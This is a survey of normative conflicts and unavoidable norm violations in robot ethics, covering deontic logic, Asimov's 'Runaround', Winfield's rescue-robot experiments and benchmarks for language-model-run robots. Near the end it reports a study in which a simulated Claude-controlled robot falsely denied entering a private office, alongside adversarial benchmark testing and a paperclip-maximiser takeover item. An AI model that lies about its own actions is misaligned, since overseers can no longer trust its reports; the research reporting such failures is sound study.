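# Normative conflicts and unavoidable norm violations in robot ethics

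## What a conflict of norms is, and when a violation cannot be avoided

Robot ethics is the study of how robots ought to behave and how people ought to design and use them. Here "robot" includes self-driving cars and unpiloted aircraft as well as machines that carry trays or sweep floors. Engineers give robots rules to follow, and the people around them expect them to follow many unwritten rules too. Sometimes two of these rules conflict, so that a robot must break one to follow the other. Philosophers, lawyers and logicians studied such conflicts in people long before robots existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

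A robot that works in a shop might have instructions to answer the phone at once when a customer calls and to serve customers at the till between ten and eleven. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, gives much the same pair of rules to an imaginary shop worker called Andy. The robot may have no trouble for weeks, until the phone rings at twenty past ten while somebody is paying. If the robot picks up, it abandons the customer at the till. If it goes on serving, the call goes unanswered, and if it freezes, it follows neither instruction.

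A norm is a rule or standard, moral, legal, social or professional, for what an agent ought or ought not to do. It may be an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. An agent violates a norm by leaving undone what the norm requires or by doing what it forbids. A normative conflict is a situation in which an agent ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Logicians write it like this:

Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

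The letters φ and ψ stand for any two actions. O means "the agent ought to", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ◇ means "it is possible to". The formula means that the agent ought to do φ and ought to do ψ, but cannot do both. If φ is answering the phone and ψ is serving at the till, the formula describes the shop at twenty past ten. Every option the robot then has leaves out at least one of these actions, and standing still leaves out both. A violation is unavoidable when every option open to the agent at that point, including inaction, breaks some norm.

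The logician Lou Goble, in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, lets "possible" here mean anything from logically consistent to practicable for this agent in this situation. What is practicable for a robot depends on its speed, battery charge and number of arms, so two norms may conflict for one model but not for another. A conflict can also involve more than two norms. A robot with three parcels due at noon in three buildings may be able to deliver any two of them on time but not all three.

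A conflict need not be a hard choice. In Goble's example, Ada has promised to take her son to the circus on the afternoon of a committee meeting. If the meeting hardly matters, she should go to the circus. The conflict is resolvable, though she still ought, in the relevant sense, to do each thing. Ada could also escape the conflict by resigning from the committee, which would remove one of the obligations. A shop robot cannot resign, but its owner can rewrite its instructions.

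### How two norms can clash

In *On Law and Justice* (1959), the legal scholar Alf Ross distinguished three ways two norms can conflict. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) restates them for software agents. A hotel robot can illustrate all three.

- **Total-total.** Both norms cover exactly the same act in the same circumstances and give opposite verdicts. The day manager orders the robot to leave a newspaper outside every door at seven, and the night manager orders it not to.
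- **Total-partial.** The cases under one norm all fall inside the cases under the other. The robot must never enter a guest's room, and it must enter a guest's room when the smoke alarm there goes off. It can never obey the alarm rule without breaking the privacy rule, but on most days it can obey the privacy rule without trouble.
- **Intersection.** The norms overlap in some cases, and each also has cases of its own. The robot must deliver every pharmacy order, and it must make no deliveries after ten at night. Only a late pharmacy order sets the two against each other.

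Programmers of multi-agent systems have adopted lawyers' old maxims for resolving such conflicts. Olson and colleagues list them: under these maxims, the norm that prevails is the more specific one (*lex specialis*), the more recent one (*lex posterior*), or the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*). The smoke-alarm rule is more specific than the privacy rule, so a programmer would read it as an exception: never enter a guest's room unless the alarm is sounding. An "unless" clause that states when a rule does not apply is called a defeater, and adding this one removes the conflict.

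Some norms only appear to conflict. Olson and colleagues show that "you must cook on Monday" is compatible with "helping to cook is optional", because a duty to do something general is not a duty to do it in every particular way. One usual test for a conflict is whether the agent can comply with both norms. *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective* (2017) reports the legal theorist Hamner Hill's objection that this test misses conflicts between a prohibition and a permission. Such conflicts do not make a violation unavoidable, because only requirements and prohibitions can force one. If a city permits delivery robots on a path and the landowner forbids them, the disagreement still needs to be resolved, but the robot can stay off the path without violating either norm.

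The shop robot's conflict does not fit this scheme as neatly. Its two rules are about different acts, and they conflict because the robot has only one body and the phone rang while it was serving at the till. Nothing in the wording of the rules makes the two acts incompatible. The maxims do not settle which rule takes priority, since neither is an exception to the other and the same manager may have issued both at the same time.

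*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) sets out the British philosopher Bernard Williams's 1965 view that moral conflicts generally arise because circumstances make two separate duties incompatible. Agamemnon, in the Greek legend, seems to face a flat contradiction, because he ought to kill his daughter so that his fleet can sail, and he ought not to kill her. Williams redescribed this as a duty to further the expedition and a duty to refrain from the killing. Agamemnon could have fulfilled both if no goddess had been holding up the fleet. For engineers, this means that checking the rulebook for contradictory wording will find the conflict over the newspapers but not the one involving the ringing phone. To find conflicts of the second kind, somebody has to imagine or simulate the situations the robot will meet.

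### Why standard deontic logic has no room for a conflict

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe deontic logic as the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard form, it cannot easily describe the shop robot's situation. Goble names four core principles, each of which looks harmless. In the formulas, → means "if … then" and □ means "necessarily".

| Principle | Formula | In words |
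|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | (Oφ ∧ Oψ) → O(φ ∧ ψ) | If the agent ought to do each of two things, it ought to do both. |
| "Ought" implies "can" | Oφ → ◇φ | If the agent ought to do something, it can do it. |
| Inheritance | □(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ) | If doing φ necessarily involves ψ, and the agent ought to do φ, it ought to do ψ. |
| Consistency | Oφ → ¬O¬φ | If the agent ought to do something, it is not also obliged to leave it undone. |

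Now put in the conflict.

1. Oφ: the robot ought to answer the phone.
2. Oψ: the robot ought to serve at the till.
3. ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ): it cannot do both.
4. O(φ ∧ ψ): it ought to do both (from 1 and 2, by aggregation).
5. ◇(φ ∧ ψ): it can do both (from 4, because "ought" implies "can").

Line 5 contradicts line 3. The other two principles also lead to a contradiction. The robot ought to serve at the till, which necessarily involves not answering the phone, so by inheritance it ought not to answer the phone. But it also ought to answer it, and consistency rules out having both obligations. These principles therefore imply that normative conflicts never happen.

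Suppose a logician holds that such conflicts do happen, and drops both "ought implies can" and consistency to allow for them. Line 4, an obligation to do the impossible, still stands. Let χ be any act, such as flooding the stockroom. The robot cannot both answer and serve, so there is no possible situation in which it does both but does not flood the stockroom. Therefore □((φ ∧ ψ) → χ) is true, and Oχ follows by inheritance, which means the robot ought to flood the stockroom. The same steps prove that it ought not to. Logicians call this normative explosion, or deontic explosion. One conflict between two shop rules has made everything obligatory, so a robot that reasoned this way would have no guidance.

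No single revision is enough, and each has a drawback. Goble points out that anyone who accepts conflicts must reject or revise either aggregation or "ought implies can", and either inheritance or consistency. To avoid explosion, they must also weaken aggregation or inheritance.

Williams gave up aggregation. He said that an agent in a conflict thinks that he ought to do each thing, but does not think that he ought to do both. That sounds right for the shop robot, but other cases need aggregation. In an example Beirlaen borrows from the philosopher John Horty, Smith ought by law to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. He plainly ought to perform alternative service, but nobody can derive this without aggregation. Beirlaen therefore proposes to aggregate two obligations only when the agent can fulfil both.

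This is sensible, but it does not prevent the problem if inheritance stays as strong as in the table. The robot ought to answer the phone, so by inheritance it ought to answer the phone or sing. It also ought to serve at the till. It can fulfil both of these obligations, but only by serving and singing, so it ought to sing. This reasoning has the same form as Smith's, so it is hard to block the bad inference while keeping the good one.

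Weakening inheritance blocks the inference about the song, but a robot may then no longer be able to reason from "deliver the vase unbroken" to "do not drop the vase". Giving up consistency is more drastic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* cites the logician E. J. Lemmon's remark that only truisms and paradoxes would remain. Anyone who gives up "ought implies can" has to accept obligations that nobody could fulfil, and must still prevent explosion. Paraconsistent logics change the underlying rules of inference so that a contradiction no longer entails everything.

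Or one can leave all four principles alone and deny that both obligations were ever fully in force.

### Does the losing obligation survive?

The best-known way of denying that obligations truly conflict comes from the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, W. D. Ross (1930) considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. He should break the promise. W. D. Ross explained this by separating a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the circumstances, from a duty proper, which is what the agent ought to do all things considered. Keeping the promise and preventing the accident are both prima facie duties, but only preventing the accident is the duty proper, so no contradiction arises between duties proper.

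W. D. Ross wrote that even when we rightly break a promise because somebody needs help, we still recognise that we have a prima facie duty to keep it. He listed several sources of such duties: promises, past wrongs that call for reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and not injuring others, which he thought more stringent than doing good. He gave no fixed ranking of the whole list. Promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, but it yields when the promise is comparatively trivial and the good at stake very great. He also thought that no principle could determine the result. He compared judging what to do in a particular case to judging the beauty of a poem, and said that whoever acts on such a judgement takes a "moral risk". His theory therefore gives engineers a list of considerations but no formula for weighing them, so the numerical weights that some robots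 use must come from another source.

A strict ranking of norms would give an answer whenever two different norms clash, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no ranking can help when a single norm conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard in a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and adds that both will die if she refuses. The duty to protect one's child is a reason to save each of them, and it makes no sense to say that this duty outweighs itself.

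Cases like Sophie's are the main examples cited by people who believe in genuine dilemmas, conflicts in which neither obligation overrides the other, so the agent does wrong whatever it does. Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, defended their existence in 1980 and argued that they are not a sign of a faulty moral code. She defined rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them. The shop's two rules are consistent in this sense, since in some possible world the phone never rings while a customer is at the till, but they still conflict in the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts her logical point but notes that it is no comfort to someone facing the conflict. Certifying that a robot's rules are consistent in Marcus's sense would also be of little use to a manufacturer, because the rules could still conflict in practice.

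Williams and Marcus both relied on moral residue, which is the remorse an agent still feels, or the apology or compensation it still owes, after taking the best available option. The usual example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who in occupied France had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with a mother who had nobody else. The argument is that he will rightly feel guilty about his mother if he joins and about the war if he stays. On this argument, guilt is right only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong either way and the dilemma is genuine.

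McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, attacked this argument by asking whether the student ought to feel regret or remorse. Regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost or something bad has happened, even if nobody could have prevented it, whereas remorse includes the belief that one did wrong. An argument based on regret therefore does not show that the student did wrong, and one based on remorse assumes it. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Edmund Santurri, an army medic who must amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but will not think that she acted wrongly.

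This reply seems to succeed, at least against the argument as stated, but it does not show that there are no dilemmas. McConnell still had to say what the student should have done if he did not face a dilemma. His answer was that we may not know, just as historians can have evidence for two conflicting hypotheses without concluding that neither is true. This answer works for Sartre's student, who could not foresee how much use he would be to either side. It works less well for Sophie, because no further fact would settle her choice. Opponents of dilemmas say instead that she has a single duty to save one or the other, which she fulfils by saving either. People readily accept such a duty when a swimmer can reach only one of two drowning strangers, but less readily when every option is something that one must never do.

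The philosopher Lisa Tessman builds her position on that reluctance. She told the Blog of the APA, in *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), that in some conflicts neither requirement is "negotiable", so the one the agent decides against stays in effect and the agent fails to fulfil it. A requirement is negotiable if some other good can make up for breaking it. A non-negotiable requirement protects something that nothing else can replace, and breaking it imposes "a cost that no one should have to bear", as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from her book *Moral Failure*. She uses Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities central to human dignity to set that threshold. She accepts that her position means rejecting "ought implies can". In a response to her critics, Tessman (2016) argued that the process by which people construct moral requirements need not remove the conflicts between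 them.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly pointed out to Tessman that people who fail at an impossible task often judge that they failed morally, while nobody around them thinks so, and asked why we should side with the person who feels guilty. Tessman replied, in the same interview with the Blog of the APA, that we want others to find harming us in certain ways unthinkable, not merely wrong. Someone who finds such harm unthinkable will feel the failure even when it was inevitable. This explains why the feeling is valuable, but it is less clear whether it also makes the feeling accurate. *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, a thesis by Lane (2025), pursues this doubt. It starts from two beliefs that most people share: an act that is right all things considered cannot also be wrong, and someone who has acted rightly in a terrible situation may still fittingly be distressed. Lane keeps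 both beliefs and, borrowing from the philosopher Susan Wolf, traces the distress to a virtue of taking responsibility for what one's actions bring about, whether or not one was at fault.

Philosophers still disagree about whether genuine dilemmas exist, and it would be rash to build a robot on the assumption that they will settle the question soon. But both sides can hold that the student should explain himself to his mother. W. D. Ross, who allowed no genuine dilemmas, thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still make it up somehow to the person it was made to. A robot may have no feelings about breaking a norm, but it or its owner can apologise, explain and pay compensation.

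### After the violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that applies only after another obligation has been violated. For example, the shop robot ought to answer the phone, but if it does not, it ought to call back. Institutions have many such second-best duties, and any robot that will sometimes break a norm needs them.

Obligations that arise when another obligation is violated also cause trouble for standard deontic logic, as a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows. Suppose a robot ought to answer the phone. It also ought to be the case that if it answers, it does not ring back, since a second call would be unnecessary. If it does not answer, it ought to ring back. It does not answer. The first two statements imply that the robot ought not to ring back, and the last two imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic, as Olson and colleagues summarise it, treats an act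 as obligatory when the agent performs it in every ideal world. In an ideal world the robot answered the phone, so it has no missed call to return. Logicians usually respond with a conditional obligation, "given that the call went unanswered, ring back", which they evaluate by ranking only the situations that are still possible.

How accountable the robot or its owner is also depends on why the violation happened. A justification is a reason why breaking the norm was right. An excuse is a reason to blame someone less, or not at all, for a violation that was still wrong. W. D. Ross drew a similar line. He wrote that someone who breaks an engagement to prevent an accident is "justified in breaking" it, but that someone who acts wrongly on incomplete knowledge is only "not to be blamed". If the robot lets the phone ring because the customer at the till has collapsed and needs help, it has a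 justification, or its operator has one on its behalf. If a faulty microphone missed the sound, there is at most an excuse, and someone should repair the microphone.

Someone may also be to blame for an earlier action that led to the conflict. Philosophers since Aquinas have distinguished conflicts that an agent brings on itself, for instance by making two promises that it knows to be incompatible. McConnell did not count these as genuine dilemmas, because the agent had to do something wrong to get into them. Thomas E. Hill, Jr., quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, insisted that morality must still tell such a person how to act rightly from that point on. Both points apply to robots, though the robot rarely made the promises. A manager gave one machine two jobs, and at twenty past ten every option violated a norm. A week earlier, the manager could have prevented this in several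 ways, such as by using an answering machine. This is a conflict avoidable by foresight, meaning one that an earlier action or a different design would have prevented.

Three questions therefore apply to any robot in this position: whether foresight could have avoided the conflict, whether one norm overrides the other, and what is owed afterwards. In the shop, foresight could have avoided the conflict with little effort. Whether one norm overrides the other depends on the call, since a customer asking about opening hours can wait, unlike one reporting a gas leak in the building. Afterwards, the caller should get a call back and perhaps an apology, and if the same thing happens every morning, the shop owes its customers a better arrangement.

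## Asimov's "Runaround" and a robot that could not choose whom to rescue

Isaac Asimov's science-fiction story *Runaround* (1942) is about a robot that gets stuck, much as the shop robot might between the phone and the till. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, have come to Mercury to reopen a mining station, and the photocells that protect them from the sun are failing. The repair requires selenium, which only their robot, Speedy, can fetch. Donovan sends him to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later he has not returned, and Donovan's radio fixes show Speedy circling the pool.

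Powell finds the explanation in the Three Laws of Robotics, which Asimov set out in full for the first time in this story:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The "unless" clauses are defeaters. They rank the laws lexicographically, which means that no amount of compliance with a lower law can outweigh a breach of a higher one. In theory, then, Speedy should obey his order to go to the pool even if it destroys him.

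Each law acts in Speedy's brain as a "potential", a force that can be stronger or weaker. An order, under the Second Law, normally produces a stronger force than danger does under the Third. But Speedy was expensive, so the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in his model, and Donovan gave the order casually, which weakened the Second Law's force. Carbon monoxide from a volcanic vent near the pool attacks iron, Speedy's main ingredient, and the danger grows as he gets closer. At a certain distance the two forces are equal. The Third Law pushes him back if he goes nearer, and the Second Law pulls him in if he moves away, so he keeps circling the pool at that distance.

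This is hard to fix, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the order pulls Speedy in with a constant strength of 3 and the danger pushes him away with a strength of 600/r, where r is his distance from the gas in metres. The two balance at r = 200. Donovan's first idea is to increase the danger by throwing jars of oxalic acid near Speedy, because the acid gives off carbon monoxide when hot. Twice as much gas would make the push 1,200/r and move the balance out to 400 metres. In the story Speedy does back away, but the gas disperses and he drifts in again. Powell realises that they can only move the point of balance. An order of strength 30 would have moved it in to 20 metres, but by now Speedy no longer responds to orders.

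Powell ends the deadlock by walking into the sunlight until he is too far from the shade to get back on his own. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him to safety. The engineers then order Speedy to get selenium from a different pool no matter what, and he returns in 42 minutes.

The laws were clearly ranked, but Speedy got stuck because he weighed them against each other. Circling did badly under both the Second and Third Laws, since he brought no selenium and was already limping. A robot that followed the ranking strictly would not have got stuck, but it would have destroyed itself to obey even the most trivial order, which is a reason for a manufacturer to prefer weights. With foresight, Donovan could also have avoided the conflict by saying that the errand was urgent or by choosing one of the other two pools on his map.

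The ranking would not help a robot that could reach only one of two people in danger, because the First Law would conflict with itself, as Sophie's duty to protect her children did.

### The consequence engine

Roboticists in Bristol set up that situation with real machines. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot called an e-puck what they call a consequence engine, a simulator that tests the robot's possible actions before it carries one out. The engine runs in a loop:

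1. It takes in the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates each action the robot could take next and predicts what would happen to the robot and to the others.
3. It scores each predicted outcome for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It applies a rule to the scores and recommends an action to the robot's ordinary controller.

The paper illustrates this with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground.

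| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in. |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in. |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person. |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in. |

The rule resembles Asimov's First and Third Laws. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it bumps into her, because every other action lets her fall.

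Even this case with one person involves an unavoidable violation, because the First Law forbids both injuring people and standing by while they come to harm, and the robot has to do one or the other. The scores resolve this conflict by putting a collision the robot causes on the same scale as a fall it fails to prevent, which is a moral decision. A designer who agreed with W. D. Ross that not injuring people is the more stringent duty might give the collision a higher number.

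In the experiment, a second e-puck, H, stood in for the person. The hole was virtual, a square 60 centimetres across that H could not detect. Every half second, the engine simulated about thirty possible actions, looking ten seconds ahead. A laptop ran the simulations and an external tracking system supplied the positions, so the robot was not as self-contained as described. When the robot was alone, it steered round the hole every time. When H headed for the hole, the robot saved it in every run by leaving its own route and cutting across H's path, which made H swerve to avoid a collision. The robot then carried on to its goal.

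### Two people and one rescuer

For the next trial the team added a third robot, H2, as a second person. H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, and the rescuer had no rule for choosing between them. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, reported the results of 33 runs:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both saved | 3 | 9% |
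| One saved | 16 | 48% |
| Neither saved | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 runs where the robot saved nobody, it had time to reach one of the two. The videos showed it setting off towards one, detecting the danger to the other almost at once, and turning back, until it was too late to save either. Many of the successes were due to luck. The machines never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes registered one danger before the other and the robot went ahead with that rescue. In three runs it finished quickly enough to rescue the other as well.

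The Bristol researchers later moved the design to small humanoid NAO robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, put the simulation in a separate "ethical layer" that checks each proposed action before the robot performs it. The layer reduces the predicted outcomes for robot and human to a single number that rates how desirable the action is. They write that how the layer calculates this number determines which ethical rules the robot implements.

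In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) reported five runs with a NAO robot as rescuer and two other NAOs in danger. In three runs, the rescuer headed for one of the endangered robots and then switched to the other. Winfield called the rescuer "pathologically indecisive".

Three features combined to cause this. The two rescues had nearly equal scores, the program had no rule for ties, and the engine restarted its comparison about once a second on the NAO and twice a second on the e-puck. It kept no record of its last decision, so it did not favour a rescue already under way. The same frequent restarts had made the single rescue reliable, because they corrected for the engine's assumption that H would travel in a straight line, which H did not quite do.

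### What a switching cost can fix

A programmer can end the indecision by penalizing changes of course. Suppose H and H2 will each reach the hole in nine seconds. The robot starts midway between them and needs six seconds of driving to head off either one. Once a second it gives each rescue a danger score, which for simplicity is the estimated danger to the person it would leave behind. Both people are in equal danger, about 9 out of 10, but sensor noise shifts the estimates slightly. The robot chooses the rescue with the lower score.

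| Seconds elapsed | Score for going to H | Score for going to H2 | Robot heads for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 9.1 | H |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.0 | H2 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.2 | H |
| 3 | 9.1 | 9.0 | H2 |

After four seconds the robot is back where it started. It has five seconds left and needs six, so it saves nobody.

Now add a cost c to any option that abandons a rescue already under way. If D(a) is the score for carrying on and D(b) the score for switching, the robot switches only when

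D(b) + c < D(a)

With c = 0.5, switching to H2 after one second scores 9.0 + 0.5 = 9.5, against 9.2 for carrying on, so the robot carries on. The scores are 9.7 against 9.0 at two seconds and 9.5 against 9.1 at three, and the robot reaches H after six seconds. The value of c has to be larger than the differences that noise produces, here 0.2, and smaller than any difference that ought to change the decision. If H stops short of the hole, the danger of leaving H behind falls to 0, switching scores 0.5, and the robot turns round at once. A better simulation would also help, since it would show at three seconds that the robot could no longer reach H2 in time.

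None of this settles who should be saved. H survives in this example because one noisy reading came out at 9.0 and another at 9.1, and the switching cost then kept the robot from changing its choice. If the first two scores had been exactly equal, the robot would have needed a coin toss or a default to make its first choice. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that the robots in Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn* choose at random between equally bad options and then stick to the choice.

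A coin toss gives both people the same chance of rescue, which is the best argument for it when nothing else distinguishes them. People may still object that a manufacturer has no right to decide by lottery whether a stranger survives, or that something does distinguish the two, such as one being a child. Defaults are harder to defend because they always favour the same kind of person, sometimes without anyone intending it. Winfield mentions in a footnote that the NAO rescuer would in practice favour the slower of the two, as a side effect of how it selected actions. In a hospital corridor that might mean favouring the frail, which some people would welcome, but nobody had decided on it. The same questions are more pressing for cars that cannot avoid a collision.

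Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-breaking rule but chose not to, because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. They have a fair point about who has the authority to decide, but leaving the rule out was not neutral, because without it the robot lost both "lives" in 14 of the 33 runs. Any rule that made the robot commit to one rescue would probably have done better, since the robot never failed when there was only one person to save.

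### A dilemma or a fault?

Winfield called the trial an ethical dilemma and wondered whether it was the first experimental test of a robot facing one. Whether the dilemma was genuine depends on one's view. If the robot's only duty was to save one or the other, it fulfilled that duty in 19 runs and failed in 14. Those who believe in genuine dilemmas may add that in the 16 runs with one rescue, the person who fell was still wronged. On either view, the 14 double losses were an avoidable engineering fault.

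A different design might have avoided the conflict. In other Bristol experiments that Winfield describes, the rescuer could call out "danger!", and if the robot playing the human answered "ok, understood", the rescuer left it alone. A single shout or a fence around the hole can warn two people at once.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield answered the title's question about his own robot with "not very". The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had read the paper and told him that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, which is a much weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield also placed the robot on a four-step scale by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest step covers any machine whose use has ethical effects, the second machines that designers have made safe, the third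 machines that can reason about ethics, and the highest agents that can make moral judgements and justify them. Winfield put his robot on the third step because it compares predicted harms, though that is a loose use of "reason about ethics". The robot cannot justify what it does, and he called it an "ethical zombie".

This matters to whoever falls into the hole, because only the designers could justify saving H instead of H2, and they had deliberately not done so.

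### Written laws for robots run by language models

Winfield's team had to translate a small part of Asimov's laws into scores and an if-then rule. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, opens with the plot of "Runaround" and quotes a roboticist's 2009 complaint about the laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Many newer robots run on vision-language models, which take in text and images, so a programmer can now write the rules in English at the start of the model's instructions. The paper calls such a set of rules a constitution.

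The team had a model generate rules from pictures instead of writing them by hand. Software edited ordinary photographs of homes and offices to add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table, and the model described possible accidents and wrote rules to prevent them. In a second process, a language model generated a case in which a rule gives a bad result, rewrote the rule to handle that case, and repeated these steps. In the team's example, the First Law forbids a robot to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The model's amendment is a defeater that lets the robot act when this minimises harm.

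To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark, which asks a model whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it violates the constitution, and compares the answers with people's judgements. They also ran it in an adversarial mode, telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow any constitution it had. Guessing scores about 50%. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model they used:

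| Rules given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement in adversarial mode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| The Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| The Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% |

Asimov's Three Laws did better than one might expect, given that they were written as a plot device. Amendment improved many of the generated constitutions but made the Three Laws worse, perhaps because "minimise harm" relies more on the model's own interpretation of harm, which the adversarial mode had inverted. The best constitution ran to about 300,000 characters, too long for most people to check.

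These figures offer little evidence about conflicts between rules. One part of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Dilemmas, does present competing objectives of the kind Speedy faced, but it is small and some of its questions are easy. In one, an AI ordered to make as many paper clips as possible must choose between taking over the world economy and making a reasonable number. The benchmark's question, "Does this instruction violate the constitution?", is useful when some option breaks no rule, but if every option breaks one, the answer is always yes. A filter that blocked every violation would then leave the robot standing still while both people fell into the hole. Sermanet and colleagues propose a filter of roughly this kind, a separate "safety brain", though they did not build the full system.

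The generated rules can conflict. One constitution requires the robot to obtain consent before any action and to activate emergency systems without hesitation when a situation becomes unsafe. If the robot finds someone unconscious on the floor, it cannot do both. The process that assembled this constitution was supposed to exclude rules that introduced ethical conflicts, but these two seem compatible until such a case arises. Sermanet and colleagues say that future work should detect and resolve such conflicts, and that no constitution can be perfect, so a robot also needs common sense to interpret one.

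Longer rulebooks may also lose the clear ranking in Asimov's laws, which put people's safety above the robot's. *Refusals That Bend* (2026), a study of robot planners that run on vision-language models, put 63 numbered rules in the instructions for every query. One requires the robot always to prioritise "the safety of myself and others" around hazardous materials. Because this rule doesn't rank the two, it gives no guidance to a robot that must risk itself to pull someone away from a gas leak. Layers of software can conflict too. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that combines high-level reasoning about safety with low-level collision avoidance. If collision avoidance always overrode the reasoning in such a system, the robot could never bump into someone to save her, whatever its written rules were.

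Later tests have focused on whether models detect danger and stay within limits at all. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which covers injury risks, hazards that develop on video, and the physical limits of a given robot, such as how much force it may use. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work sites, reports that every leading model in that test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025. Google DeepMind added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

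Newer models still have trouble when they control a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rates do not predict what would happen in a real home. Unlike Winfield's robot, a robot run by a language model can give people the account it owes them after breaking a norm, but that account may be false. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had.

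## Care and therapy robots: patient comfort against procedure and therapeutic benefit

Care robots can face conflicts in which someone is in pain but no one's life is at risk. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz imagines a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It prepares food, makes sure the patient takes the prescribed medicine, and tries to minimize the patient's pain. It must also consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication.

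One morning, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help find a more comfortable position, but the patient asks for pain medicine instead. The robot knows that the medicine is appropriate and would have no side effects. It tries repeatedly to reach the supervisor, but the wireless connection is down. The robot can either give the medicine and break the rule about consulting the supervisor, or wait and let the patient suffer needlessly. Scheutz calls this a moral dilemma, but he uses the term loosely and takes no position on whether genuine dilemmas exist.

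### Why simple repairs fail

Scheutz argues that programmers cannot solve such cases by patching an ordinary robot program. Suppose the program contains a rule of the form "in situation S, do A", and A turns out to be morally wrong in S. A programmer might try four repairs in turn:

1. Put A on a list of forbidden actions. The robot no longer does A, but it may now do nothing, and sometimes that is wrong too.
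2. Put inaction on the list as well. The robot then has to do something else, which may also be wrong.
3. Tell the robot to take the best action that is not on the list. This works until every action is on the list. The rule then gives no answer, so the robot does nothing, which the list forbids.
4. Tell the robot that when everything is forbidden, it should take the action with the highest utility, the number it normally uses to compare its options.

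The third repair can be written as a formula:

a* = argmax U(a), for a in P(S)

P(S) is the set of possible actions in S that are not forbidden, U(a) is the utility of action a, and "argmax" picks the action with the highest utility. On that morning P(S) is empty, because giving the medicine breaks the consultation rule and every other action leaves the patient in pain, which is also forbidden.

The fourth repair always produces an answer, but engineers designed U for other purposes. If it measures battery charge and finished chores, the robot will wait, because waiting uses hardly any energy. Scheutz gives the example of a robot that finds a badly wounded person and calls for help instead of carrying them to hospital, because carrying them would use too much energy.

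Scheutz sees several obstacles to the obvious next step of including moral values in the utility function. The robot may not know how much harm an action would do, and finding out may itself be harmful. For example, a military vehicle carrying wounded soldiers would put them at risk by making a detour to see whether it could rescue another. The calculation may also take too long. And some people hold that certain rights, such as the right to life, should never enter such a calculation. But if some violations are never acceptable and every option involves one of them, the robot has no acceptable option, which is the same problem as in the third repair.

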